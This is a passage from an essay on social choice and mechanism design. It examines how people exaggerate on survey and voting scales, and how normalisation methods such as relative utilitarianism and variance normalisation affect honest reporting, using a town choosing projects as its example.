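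One dishonest answer can do some harm even on a bounded scale. Hossain and Shah prove that a single strategic person can multiply the total squared error by a factor that grows in proportion to the size of the group. Suppose nine people want an outcome of 1, a tenth wants 0.9, and reports must lie between 0 and 1. The honest mean is 0.99. If the tenth person reports 0, the mean falls to 0.9 and the total squared error is ten times as large. The harm is still small, because the other nine end up only 0.1 away from what they wanted. On an unbounded scale, the tenth person could get any outcome.

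The argument therefore doesn't require most people to be dishonest. If everybody tells the truth except one person, that person decides.

### When the other assumptions fail

People who want the same thing have no reason to exaggerate. If Ana and Ben both wanted half the hours to go to swimming lengths, they could say so. But even a small disagreement is enough to start them exaggerating, and when a town has a fixed budget, people who have never thought about each other's hobbies compete for the same money.

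Caring about everyone's welfare might not be enough to stop people from exaggerating. If Ana wants whichever project is best overall and trusts Ben to be honest, she should be honest too. But if she suspects that he is exaggerating, the best thing she can do for the town may be to exaggerate in the other direction. Rausser and colleagues quote an online reputation management company, which tells businesses that the only realistic way to deal with false reviews is to have an overwhelming majority of positive ones.

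Ana may also not know what Ben has said. When the town is choosing between the library and the pool, this gives her more reason to exaggerate, because a claim of 1,000 beats every claim that 4 would beat and many others too. When the town is setting opening hours, it gives her a reason to be careful. If she reports −1,000 and Ben honestly reports 0.7, the mean is about −500, and the town will presumably reserve no hours for swimming lengths. This is further from the 0.3 she wants than the 0.5 she would have got by being honest. Uncertainty about other people's answers may therefore restrain exaggeration about how much to provide, but not about which project to build.

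People may not know, or think about, what the optimiser does with their answers. Rausser and colleagues suggest that many people, perhaps most, pass up the chance to be strategic when they review a restaurant or evaluate a teacher. An optimiser could try to discourage strategic answers by keeping its aggregation rule secret. This seems a weak protection to me, since people only need to guess that bigger numbers have more effect, and a government would find it hard to justify hiding how it uses what its citizens tell it.

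The last assumption, that people don't mind lying, is the least realistic. Many people dislike lying even when nobody can catch them, though experiments give mixed results on how much this matters. Renault and Trannoy describe one by Marchese and Montefiori, which found no strong misrepresentation when the outcome was the average of people's votes. The result fell between what honest and fully strategic voters would produce. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, asked groups of five people to make collective choices under several rules, and found that people persistently misreported when the outcome was the mean. They were more sincere under the median, where misreporting doesn't help them, which suggests that they were responding to the incentive and not just answering carelessly.

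These experiments are better evidence about whether people will misreport than about how far they would go without a limit. If people feel worse about bigger lies, or if the town penalizes bigger lies more heavily, exaggeration will stop somewhere, but at different points for different people, and those with the fewest scruples will have the most influence.

People also overcome their scruples more easily when the stakes are higher. Rausser and colleagues give the example of LIBOR, an interest rate based on an average of banks' own estimates of what it would cost them to borrow. The banks had a financial interest in the result, and charges that they had manipulated it led to huge settlements. Their estimates did not grow without limit, presumably because an implausibly high one would have attracted attention, so in practice the banks faced an upper bound even if nobody had written it down.

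### The utility monster

We have assumed so far that very large numbers are lies, but some could be true. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. If we ought to maximise total welfare, it seems we ought to give the monster everything. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but it is also a problem for anyone who has to interpret the survey answers.

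Suppose a third resident, Cleo, reports that she would get a million units of welfare from a statue. If she is a utility monster, the town should build the statue if it wants to maximise total welfare. If she has an ordinary liking for statues and has multiplied it by a million, the town should ignore her. The town sees the same number in both cases. It can't tell them apart by watching what she does, because a monster and an ordinary person with the same relative preferences make the same choices. Both would give up the same number of evenings to raise money for the statue.

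The philosopher Derek Parfit replied to Nozick that such a creature would have to be millions of times happier than anybody we know. The town could reasonably decide that no such person lives there and throw out Cleo's answer. A town that judged projects by their lowest report could also throw out a report of minus a million.

Less extreme answers are much harder to handle. Suppose Dan has a painful condition that warm water relieves, and he reports 40 for the pool when nobody else reports more than 5 for anything. He may well be telling the truth, since relief from constant pain could be worth eight times as much as a nice place to read. But a healthy swimmer who multiplied an honest 4 by ten would also report 40. If the town discards answers like this, it will ignore some of the people with the most at stake, who were the main reason to ask how much people cared instead of holding a vote.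 If it accepts such answers, every keen swimmer has a reason to write 40.

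## What a bounded scale changes and what it leaves

The simplest way for the town to stop people from writing 40 or a million is to accept only answers from 0 to 10. Cleo's million then becomes a 10, and nobody can rate one project more than ten points above another.

Ana now does best by giving the library 10 and the pool 0, and Ben by doing the reverse. Each project gets 10 points, so the town tosses a coin. This is an equilibrium, which the unbounded scale lacked, because neither can claim more and either would lose outright by claiming less. But both are still exaggerating, and the town can no longer tell that Ben cares three times as much as Ana. The coin toss produces 2 units of true welfare on average, while the pool would have produced 3.

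With more residents, the survey turns into a majority vote if everyone uses the whole scale. Suppose 60 people each prefer the library by 1 point and 40 people each prefer the pool by 3. The pool wins 120 to 60 if everyone is honest, but the library wins 600 to 400 if everyone uses the whole scale. With only two projects, using the whole scale is your best answer whatever other people do, because a bigger gap can only help the project you prefer.

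### Full marks or nothing

Adding up ratings on a bounded scale is already a method of voting, known as evaluative voting or range voting. Voters rate every candidate on a fixed scale, and the candidate with the highest total wins (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017, *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*). If the only ratings are 0 and 1, it becomes approval voting, where people say which candidates they support.

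With three or more options, people also have to decide what to do about the ones in the middle. Suppose Eva, Finn and Gus are choosing between projects A, B and C on a scale from 0 to 1, and these are their honest values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Finn | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Gus | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

B wins if they are all honest. But if Eva reports 0 for B, its total falls to 1 and her favourite, A, wins.

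Finn gets nothing from A, so he can respond by raising his report for C from 0.2 to 1. C then wins with 2 points, even though it had the lowest honest total. Eva now has a reason to give B full marks, which brings it level with C. Finn can then drop C to 0, and B wins. Eva can go back to giving B nothing, and they can continue like this forever, even though the scale has limits and Gus is honest throughout. If the scale has a finite number of answers, a theorem by John Nash guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but people may have to choose their answers at random to reach it.

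Throughout this cycle, Eva gives B either 0 or 1, never her honest 0.6. This is threshold reporting, which means giving the highest mark to every option you like more than some threshold and the lowest mark to the rest.

It is easiest to see why people would do this in a large electorate, where one person's marks rarely change the result. Adding a little to Eva's mark for B matters only if B is almost tied for first place. If B overtakes A, she loses 0.4, and if B overtakes C, she gains 0.6. Let p be the chance of a close race between B and A, and q the chance of a close race between B and C. The benefit to Eva of each small addition is then proportional to

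$$0.6q - 0.4p$$

This doesn't depend on how much she has already given B, so she should give B a 1 if it is positive and a 0 if it is negative. She therefore gives B full marks if she thinks a close race between B and C is more than two-thirds as likely as one between B and A. Her score for B depends on her guess about how other people will vote as well as on how much she likes B.

In *Preference intensity representation*, Nuñez and Laslier (2014) study large elections in which voters are strategic and the rule adds up their marks. They call a ballot extremal if it is not equivalent to abstaining and is not a mixture of other ballots. For example, giving an option 5 out of 10 is a mixture of giving it 0 and giving it 10. They prove that two rules are strategically equivalent if they have the same extremal ballots, or would have the same ones after all the marks in one rule were multiplied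 by a common factor. A scale from 0 to 100 is therefore no better than a scale from 0 to 10, and neither is better than asking people to say yes or no to each option. If the town adds more points to the scale to find out how strongly people feel, strategic residents won't use them.

The result fails in small electorates, where an intermediate score can be useful. Suppose Eva doesn't know what Finn and Gus will report. If they are honest, she needs to keep B below 0.5 so that A wins. But if Gus gives A nothing and Finn gives C 0.3, A can't win, and she needs to give B more than 0.3 so that it beats C. Giving B 0.4 gets her the best available result in both cases, which neither 0 nor 1 would do. Her score is less extreme than threshold reporting, but it still isn't honest. According to *Overstating*, a related paper, voters in small electorates no longer need to overstate their preferences,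 but offering them more grades makes little difference to which candidates can win.

### How far exaggeration can move an average

A bounded scale also ends the race over the pool's opening hours, where Ana wants a share of 0.3 and Ben wants 0.7. Ana wants to report −0.1 but can't go below 0, so she reports 0 and the share falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Ben then wants to report 1.4 but can't go above 1, so he reports 1 and the share returns to 0.5, where neither can do better by changing their report.

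Both follow Renault and Trannoy's formula from earlier, r = (t − S)/w, but report 0 when it gives less than 0 and 1 when it gives more than 1.

Most people end up reporting 0 or 1 because the average can't match different results at once. Anyone who wants a higher result than the final one would raise their report if they could, so in equilibrium they must already be at 1, and anyone who wants a lower result must be at 0. Li and colleagues prove that if everyone wants a different result, at most one person reports a value between 0 and 1, and that person gets exactly the result they want.

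Renault and Trannoy also show that there is only one equilibrium result. If n people have equal weights, it is the median of a list containing the n results they want and the fractions 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. For Ana and Ben, this is the median of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which is 0.5.

The honest mean is also 0.5, but only because Ana and Ben want shares that are equally far from the middle. If Ana wanted 0.1 and Ben wanted 0.3, the honest mean would be 0.2. But Ana would report 0 and Ben would report 0.6, so the result would be 0.3, exactly what Ben wanted. He has more room to exaggerate because the share she wants is already close to the bottom of the scale. The limits therefore give an advantage to people with moderate views when most of the disagreement is near one end.

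On a scale from 0 to 1, exaggeration can move the equilibrium result at most 0.25 away from the honest mean. If the result is y, only people who want at least y report anything above 0. Nobody can report more than 1, so at least a share y of the people must want at least y, and the honest mean is at least y². The result can therefore exceed the honest mean by at most y − y², which is never more than 0.25. The same argument from the other end of the scale gives the same limit on how far the result can fall below the honest mean.

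Renault and Trannoy put the maximum gap between the honest mean and the result at about 0.21. This is correct when the honest mean is 0.5, but their own bounds allow a slightly larger gap for other honest means. If Ana wanted 0 and Ben wanted 0.5, the honest mean would be 0.25 and the result would be 0.5, a gap of 0.25.

A quarter of the opening hours is a lot, but on an unbounded scale there was no guarantee. Renault and Trannoy think the mean can be worth using even when people are strategic. If the honest mean is 0.5, exaggeration leaves the result between about 0.29 and 0.71. The median gives people no reason to exaggerate here, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

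### How much people exaggerate in practice

Some exaggeration is harmless if everyone does it to the same degree. If Ana and Ben both multiply their preferences by three, they claim 3 and 9, and the pool still wins. If they both multiply by ten, Ana claims 10 and Ben would claim 30, but the scale stops at 10, so the two projects tie. We therefore need to know how much people exaggerate before we can judge how much a bounded scale hides.

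*A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment with groups of 21 students. The students were each given a position between 0 and 20 and were paid more the closer the group's average answer came to it. When they knew how the positions were distributed, 44.4% of answers were exaggerated all the way to an end of the scale and only 8.9% were honest. These figures leave out students at 0, 10 and 20, for whom the honest and strategic answers are the same.

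Students near the middle of the scale chose one of its limits 23% of the time, compared with 58% for those near the ends. This may be because someone in the middle finds it harder to guess whether the average will be above or below their own position. If so, people with moderate views don't fully use the advantage that the limits give them.

In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had groups of five students divide a budget between three projects by averaging their proposals. Only 5.7% of the proposals were honest, leaving aside cases where honesty was the predicted strategy, and 35.8% matched the predicted equilibrium exactly. When the students didn't know what the others wanted, 21% of proposals were honest in the first round but only 2% by the fifth. They seem to have learned to exaggerate from seeing the results.

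Marchese and Montefiori (2011) found the milder exaggeration mentioned earlier in an experiment reported in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*. Puppe and Rollmann nevertheless cite the experiment as consistent with their own evidence of extreme voting.

So people exaggerate less than the theory predicts, but in these laboratory games very few answer honestly. The experiments may also encourage strategic answers, because the researchers told the students what to want and paid them for getting it. The students had no real opinion of their own to report.

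People seem to be more sincere outside the laboratory. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) let students at their university divide real money between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden, and found much less strategic behaviour than the laboratory results would suggest. French firms may be less sincere. According to Renault and Trannoy, they had to pay a training tax worth about €2 billion in 2011 but could choose which schools and colleges received it. Each school's share was in effect a weighted average of the firms' choices. Small firms in particular typically gave everything to one institution, as the theory predicts, though a firm that knew only one local college might have done the same.

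The largest field trials took place at French presidential elections, where researchers invited people to try other voting methods after casting their official vote. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports on the 2017 trial, in which voters in one town rated the eleven candidates either from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5. A strategic voter should use only the two ends of the scale, but only 11.7% of ballots on the shorter scale and 4.5% on the longer one were filled in this way. Counting only the five main candidates, the figures were still just 18% and 8.7%.

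This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use ratings, but the ballots had no effect on who became president. Baujard and colleagues expect that people would vote more strategically if a country adopted the system, because parties and the media would explain how it worked.

The trial also shows that honest voters can lose influence by not using the whole scale. About 84% of voters used the full range on the 0 to 3 scale, but only 65% did on the 0 to 5 scale. Most of the rest thought that no candidate deserved the top mark. Someone who gives their favourite 3 out of 5 and everyone else 0 has three-fifths as much influence as someone who gives their favourite 5. Baujard and colleagues count this against longer scales, because voters who are otherwise equal end up with unequal influence.

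The same thing can happen in the town. If Ben honestly claims 3 and Ana claims 10, she gets the library. The limit stops her from outweighing a thousand honest neighbours, but she can still outweigh Ben.

Even sincere voters respond to the labels on the scale. In the 2012 trial, Marine Le Pen came fifth out of ten candidates when the marks were 0, 1 and 2, but eighth when they were −1, 0 and 1. This was partly because the researchers counted a blank as 0, which was the lowest mark on the first scale and the middle mark on the second. In 2017 they counted a blank as the lowest mark on every scale, and minor candidates still generally did better when the lowest mark was negative. People seem reluctant to give a negative mark to candidates they know little about.

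### What people can no longer report

Dan gains 40 units of welfare from the pool because warm water eases his pain. On a scale from 0 to 10, with one point for each unit, he can report at most 10. If five of his neighbours each prefer the library by 5 units, and everyone reports as honestly as the scale allows, the library wins by 25 points to 10. The town chooses the library although the pool would have produced 15 more units of welfare.

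Limits on the scale hide severe harms in the same way. Suppose a new road would benefit each of 100 people by 1 unit but harm one person by 200 units by making her home unbearable. Her ratings with and without the road can differ by at most ten points, so the town counts a gain of 100 against a loss of 10 and builds the road.

The town could fit Dan's honest answer on the scale by letting each point stand for 4 units. He would then answer 10, but Ana's preference for the library would be worth only a quarter of a point. If people had to answer in whole numbers, she would round it down to 0, and so would a thousand people like her. Allowing decimals would fix the rounding, but anyone willing to exaggerate could still answer 10, like Dan.

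If the town instead asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, people who already answer 10 can't report an improvement. Suppose one project would raise the welfare of someone who answers 9 by 3 units, and another would raise the welfare of someone who answers 4 by 2 units. The first person's report can rise by only 1 point, while the second person's rises by 2, so the town chooses the project that does less good. If everyone answered 10, an optimiser that only maximised the reports would have no reason to improve anything further.

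The ceiling is a poor way to favour people who are worse off, even if some may welcome that aim. Not everybody who answers 10 has an excellent life. Some people with little education use only a few points on the scale, including the highest, so a real improvement in their lives might not show up. The ceiling also gives very satisfied people a reason to answer 7 this year, so that they can report an improvement next year.

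### Equal influence and unequal stakes

The best defence of a bounded scale is that it gives everyone the same maximum influence. Democracies don't usually give people extra votes for feeling strongly. The town has no reliable way to tell whether Cleo is a utility monster or a liar, but with a bounded scale it doesn't have to, because even if she is lying, she has no more say than anyone else who uses the whole scale.

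The objection is that people with equal influence over a decision can have very different amounts at stake. If Dan's relief from pain has the same maximum score as somebody else's enjoyment of a swim, the scale protects other people from his exaggeration by ignoring part of his welfare. It is reasonable to say that an optimiser using this scale treats people equally, but not that it maximises their total welfare. This applies to both towns and AIs, including an AI that follows the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal and works with values between 0 and 1.

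The fairness defence seems convincing when people have similar amounts at stake. If nearly everyone would gain between 1 and 5 units from a library or a pool, a claim of 40 is more likely exaggerated than true, and the town loses little by treating it as a 10. The defence is much weaker for decisions about medical care or housing, where a few people may have far more to gain or lose than others. For those decisions, the town would do better to look for evidence that is harder to fake than a survey answer. A doctor could confirm that Dan has a painful condition and that warm water helps, but not whether the relief was worth 40 units or 20.

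## Reference points and the choice of zero and unit

Asking whether Dan's relief is worth 40 units or 20 assumes that we know how big a unit is. People's choices don't tell us, so the town needs a reference point, a fixed comparison that gives each number its meaning. It can then rescale everyone's reports by a common rule before adding them up, which economists call normalisation. If U(x) is a person's number for outcome x, the rescaled number is

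$$\hat U(x) = \frac{U(x) - z}{s}$$

where z is the number that becomes 0 and s is the gap that becomes 1. The main candidates get z and s from different places:

| Reference point | Zero (z) | Unit (s) |
|---|---|---|
| A person's best and worst outcomes | worst | best − worst |
| Equal spread | average | standard deviation |
| Best and average outcomes | average | best − average |
| A basket of familiar goods | life without the basket | life with the basket − life without it |
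| Verbal anchors, from 0 to 10 | "worst possible life" | a tenth of the gap between the worst and best possible lives |

The most useful lie on an unbounded scale is to multiply every answer by a large number, but this stops working when the unit comes from the person's own answers. If Cleo multiplies all her answers by a million, her unit s also becomes a million times larger, so her rescaled answers stay the same. She can still lie about the shape of her preferences by changing the relative sizes of the gaps between her answers.

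But if the library and the pool are the only outcomes on the list, the first three methods also remove the real difference in strength between Ana's and Ben's preferences. Ana's gap of 1 and Ben's gap of 3 become equal, so the projects tie. A longer list can help. Suppose a new hospital, which the town can't afford this year, would be worth 10 units to each of them. If the town rescales from worst to best, Ana's preference for the library becomes 0.1 and Ben's preference for the pool becomes 0.3, so the pool wins. This works because the hospital happens to be worth the same to both and both report its value honestly. If Ana rates the hospital no higher than the library, her 0.1 becomes 1 and she wins. She loses nothing by understating the hospital's value, since it isn't on offer.

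### From worst to best

Relative utilitarianism scores each person's worst outcome 0 and their best 1, then adds the scores across people. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) show that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for social choice.

*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives a simpler derivation. Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, so a planner could give someone less weight for having bad taste, or more weight for unusual preferences that need protection. Börgers and Choo add three conditions. The relative weight of two people may depend only on their preferences. It may not change when people revise only their opinions of redundant options, which everyone regards as equivalent to some gamble over the others. And the planner must treat everyone alike. Together, these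 conditions make the weights equal once each person's answers run from 0 to 1. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2023) reaches the same rule by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's conditions.

None of this shows that the difference in welfare between Ana's worst and best outcomes is as large as Ben's. Börgers and Choo don't claim that it is, and they say their conditions describe how a planner might choose, not how one should. Amartya Sen objected that the rule only looks uniquely fair. The town would be just as even-handed if it set each person's worst outcome to 0 and scaled their answers to add up to 1.

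Under this rule, people can also gain by changing which outcomes are on the list. Suppose Ana proposes a third option, closing Ben's gym, which would lower his welfare by 6 units and leave hers unchanged. Ben's answers now run from −6 for the closure to 3 for the pool, so the library, at 0, is two-thirds of the way up his scale. The totals are 1.67 for the library, 1 for the pool and 0 for closing the gym. The town builds the library, even though both answered truthfully and neither wanted the gym closed.

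Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives would forbid this, because it requires the choice between two options to depend only on how people compare those two. Dhillon and Mertens quote an argument that we have to give up this condition if we want to compare people. We can't tell how strongly Ana prefers the library to the pool without knowing how both compare with something else. This seems right, but then whoever writes the list of options can influence the result.

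A short list can even make the town's choices circular. In the earlier example, Eva valued projects A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0, Finn at 0, 1 and 0.2, and Gus at 0.5, 0 and 1. If the town considers two projects at a time and rescales the answers each time, each person's preferred project scores 1 and the other scores 0, so each choice becomes a majority vote. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by two to one.

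Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prove that every method of this kind can produce such cycles if it uses only the options currently available. They would set the scale using all the options a person might ever face, weighted by how likely each one seemed before the person had any evidence. Ana would then find it harder to change the scale by proposing to close a gym. They admit that this approach is much harder to use, because people often have little idea where an option falls among all possible options.

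### Equal spread

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but the same mathematics applies to several people who disagree. They want each theory to have an "equal say", and they think that scaling from worst to best does not achieve this.

In one thought experiment, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories use a scale from 0 to 1, the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. She should then tell the truth, even if she gives the second theory only a 0.000001% chance.

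The same thing can happen with people. Suppose Hugo and Iris rate ten projects. Hugo gives five of them a 1 and the rest a 0, while Iris gives one a 1, one a 0, and the other eight 0.5. Both use the whole scale, but for two projects picked at random, Hugo's ratings differ by 0.56 on average and Iris's by only 0.20, so Hugo has nearly three times as much influence on a typical choice.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors propose dividing each person's answers by their standard deviation:

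$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sum_x p(x)\,[U(x)-\mu]^2}$$

Here p(x) is the weight given to outcome x and μ is the person's weighted average. Hugo's standard deviation is 0.5 and Iris's is about 0.22, so their average gaps become 1.11 and 0.89, which are much closer to equal.

One argument for dividing by the standard deviation starts by giving each person a list of answers that are all the same, which has no influence, and then lets everybody move their answers apart by the same distance. If we measure distance in the ordinary geometric way, everybody's answers end up with the same standard deviation. But other measures of distance support other methods, including scaling from worst to best, so this argument gives little reason to prefer the standard deviation. A second argument is based on how much each theory would gain, by its own standards, from a tiny increase in its weight. Provably, only dividing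 by the standard deviation makes this gain the same for all theories.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) derives the same method from voting. It gives each moral theory a fixed budget for voting on what an AI does, and each vote uses up the square of its size. If the votes have to represent the theory's real preferences, using the whole budget has the same effect as dividing by the standard deviation.

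Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the same three philosophers, is less convinced. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he compares five methods and finds that scaling from worst to best, which he calls the dumbest, has the best formal properties. For example, adding a copy of an existing option makes no difference to it.

When everyone's scores are given equal spread, adding copies of an option can change the winner. If Eva, Finn and Gus are honest and the town divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, B beats A by 3.77 to 3.66. If Eva then gets the town to list A three times, in different colours that nobody cares about, everybody's standard deviation changes and A wins by 4.13 to 4.11. The town could prevent this by making the three copies share the weight of one option, but it would have to decide which options count as copies. This is easy for two colours of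 paint, but might not be for two sites for the same library.

### When equal spread rewards honesty

Armstrong writes that each of these methods can give someone a reason to lie, but also that Cotton-Barratt showed that equal spread resists lying in some circumstances. These claims seem to conflict. A stronger version of the second is that equal spread rewards honesty whenever people agree about which outcomes are likely.

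We can test this on Eva's earlier lie, which was to report 0 for B instead of 0.6. These are the totals after the town divides each person's answers by their standard deviation:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 3.66 | 3.77 | 2.91 |
| Eva reports 0 for B | 3.35 | 2.31 | 2.91 |

The method does penalise her. Her false answers are more spread out than her honest ones, so the town divides them by a larger number and A loses 0.31 points. But B loses 1.46, and A wins. Finn can still respond as he did before, by raising his report for C to 1, and C then wins with 4.57 points.

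Eva's lie works because she knows what Finn and Gus have reported. Suppose instead that she is one of thousands of residents and knows nothing about the rest. Her report then matters only if two projects are almost tied. Let r(x) be her rescaled report for project x, and suppose that the chance of a close race between x and y is proportional to p(x)p(y). The expected benefit of her report is then proportional to

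$$\sum_{x<y} p(x)p(y)\,[U(x)-U(y)]\,[r(x)-r(y)]$$

where the sum counts each pair of projects once. This is the covariance between her true values and her report. The town has already fixed the standard deviation of her report, so all she can do is make its correlation with her true values as high as possible, and the honest report has a correlation of 1. If all close races are equally likely, reporting 0 for B gives her only about 80% of the benefit of being honest.

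Ignorance doesn't have this effect when answers only have to lie between 0 and 1. *Better-than-average uniform random variables and Eulerian numbers* (2024) shows that in approval voting, a voter who knows nothing about the other voters should approve every candidate she likes more than her own average. Eva's average is 0.53, so on a 0 to 1 scale she should still exaggerate by giving B a 1.

Both of Armstrong's claims are therefore true. Lying can help you if you know enough about the other reports, but honesty is best if you are one of many and know nothing about them. In their argument about influence, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord similarly assume "complete uncertainty" about how support will be divided among the theories.

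Shared beliefs matter because the town must calculate the standard deviation with the same weights p(x) that Eva uses to guess which races will be close. If the town weights all three projects equally but she has seen a poll with A and B far ahead, she should overstate the gap between A and B and understate the other gaps. Quadratic voting, in which people buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number they buy, needs a similar assumption. As *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) recounts, Lalley and Weyl proved that this pricing rule is the only optimal one if voters agree on the chance that one more vote will change the outcome.

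This condition is quite demanding for a real town. People read polls and talk to their neighbours, and a town that publishes last year's survey gives everyone a good idea of which projects are popular. Equal spread probably discourages exaggeration more than a 0 to 1 scale does, but it should not be called strategyproof.

### The best outcome and an average one

Armstrong was at first most drawn to using the gap between a person's best outcome and the average outcome as that person's unit. He reasons that the job of an AI with a single goal is to move the world from what would happen if it acted at random to the best it can achieve. One unit is then everything the AI could do for that person.

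If everyone is honest, this method gives A 3.14 points, B 2.95 and C 2.33. A now wins, although B won under both of the other methods. The town can therefore change the result by changing the method, and anyone who knows the answers in advance will have a preferred method.

The way to lie is also different. Finn gets nothing from A and wants B to win. If he raises his report for C from 0.2 to 0.5, the gap between his best and average outcomes shrinks from 0.6 to 0.5, so the town scales up all his answers. B then wins with 3.29 points to A's 3.14 and C's 3. Overrating C helps B because it makes A look like the only bad outcome.

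Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors reject the method for a related reason. It gives more influence to someone who finds most options good and a few terrible than to someone who finds most options bad and a few wonderful, even if their preferences are exactly reversed.

It is also unclear what acting at random means. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong asks whether an AI that could type A or B′ to choose between two options should count as twice as likely to choose A, because A takes less typing. He suggests replacing the random choice with a "random dictator", which picks one person at random and does whatever that person likes best. The unit becomes

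$$s_i = U_i(\text{best for } i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j U_i(\text{best for } j)$$

For Eva, Finn and Gus this gives the same result as before, because each project is one person's favourite. But Eva no longer gains by listing A in three colours, since she would still be picked only a third of the time.

Armstrong points out that the change creates a new problem by giving extra weight to people who agree with one another. Suppose nine people value a park at 1 and a car park at 0, and a tenth has the opposite preference. A random dictator would give each of the nine 0.9 on average, which is 0.1 below their maximum, and would give the tenth 0.1, which is 0.9 below. Rescaling these gaps to the same size makes each member of the majority count nine times as much as the tenth person, even though the majority would have won without the extra weight.

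Using the random dictator to set the scale also creates a new way to cheat. A reader of Armstrong's post notes that you could name a favourite that isn't quite your real one because it is especially bad for other people. The random dictator would then do worse by their standards, so their gaps would widen and the town would shrink their answers. If a random dictator actually made the decision, nobody would have a reason to lie, since a false answer could only get them something they like less.

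### Familiar goods and familiar words

All the methods so far depend on outcomes that may never happen. A reader commenting on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests giving one dollar the same value for everyone, partly because most real decisions involve small changes rather than a choice between utopia and disaster.

Money is a poor unit for comparing welfare between people, because an extra $100 usually means less to someone who is already rich. Suppose we must choose between a library for Ana and a pool for Ben. Ana is rich and would gain 0.1 units of welfare from $100, while Ben is poor and would gain 1 unit. The library is worth ten times as much to Ana as the $100, and the pool is worth three times as much to Ben. If we use each person's gain from $100 as the unit, the library wins by 10 to 3, although Ben would gain 3 units of welfare from the pool and Ana would gain only 1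 from the library.

Because a moral theory might give no importance to dollars, the same comment thread proposes a broad basket instead, such as "a small sliver of everything you own". For people, the town might use a basket of a week of good sleep, a meal with friends and a month without back pain. The value of these probably varies less between people than the value of money does, though somebody who sleeps badly or has no friends nearby would value them unusually. The town would have to decide whether that was a reason to give the person less weight.

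People gain influence by understating how much they value the basket. If Ben says that $100 is worth only 0.1 units to him, his claim on the pool rises from 3 to 30. The town could test him by offering money in exchange for something else he likes, but if he knows the purpose of the test, he may decide it is worth refusing the money.

Verbal anchors ask people to do the rescaling themselves. On Cantril's ladder, an honest answer is

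$$r = 10 \times \frac{U(\text{my life}) - U(\text{worst})}{U(\text{best}) - U(\text{worst})}$$

The two ends of the scale may drift as people's standards change, and they can also differ between people at the same moment. Suppose people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the worst possible life is worth 0 units for everybody. A woman with an incurable illness can hope for at most 60 units and has 48, so she answers 8. Her neighbour can hope for 100 and has 70, so he answers 7. If the town helps whoever reports the lowest number, it will help the neighbour, although the woman is worse off. If it maximises the sum of the answers, it will tend to favour her, because 6 extra units would raise her answer by a full point, while he would need 10.

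The town never sees the ends of the scale that each person imagines, so a false answer is very hard to detect. Someone who wants to report a 4 can imagine a more spectacular best possible life, and may not feel that they are lying. However, the wording makes it harder to change the scale by adding a project to the list.

### Changing what you want

Suppose the town has a perfect lie detector. Eva can't report 0 for B while she values it at 0.6, but if she came to hate B, A would win on the 0 to 1 scale, just as it did when she lied. By her original values, she would gain 0.4 without lying.

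The town also does nothing wrong by its own standards, since A now has the highest true welfare. But the best available total has fallen from 1.6 to 1.5 because Eva can no longer enjoy B. She also risks getting nothing from a project she used to like if enough other people support B for it to win anyway.

Scaling from worst to best gives people a reason to divide the world into things they love and things they can't stand, as Hugo does. Equal spread weakens this incentive for someone who doesn't know how others will answer, but it wouldn't stop Eva, because the totals would be the same as after her lie.

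People usually can't decide to hate a swimming pool, but they can choose to read only its critics or spend time with others who are angry about it. Some political outrage may work partly this way, even if nobody plans it. The problem would be more direct if the participants were AI systems that could edit their own goals.

### Where strategic reports can settle

Eva and Finn can go on changing their answers forever, but strategic reporting doesn't always lead to this. *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) studies people dividing a stock of goods. Each person reports a utility function, which may be false but can't treat more of a good as worse or extra amounts as more valuable the more the person has. The town then rescales each report to run from 0 to 1 and chooses the division with the highest total.

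Sobel proves that if everyone in a market gets the same income and buys what they truly want, at prices that make demand match supply, the result is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Under some further conditions, such market results are the only equilibria if people don't choose their reports at random.

Suppose the town has ten library passes and ten pool passes to share between Ana and Ben. Ana values a library pass twice as much as a pool pass, and Ben does the reverse. If each gets ten tokens and every pass costs one token, Ana buys all the library passes and Ben buys all the pool passes. By Sobel's theorem, they can also reach this division by reporting strategically to a town that uses relative utilitarianism, and neither could then do better by changing their report.

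This is a fairly good outcome, since Ana had the same income as Ben and could have bought his passes if she had preferred them. But the outcome would be the same if Ben cared about everything a thousand times as much as she did, because he would still have only ten tokens. The method also depends on having goods that can be divided, such as pool passes, so it wouldn't work for deciding whether to build a pool.

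## Rules that make honest reporting the best choice

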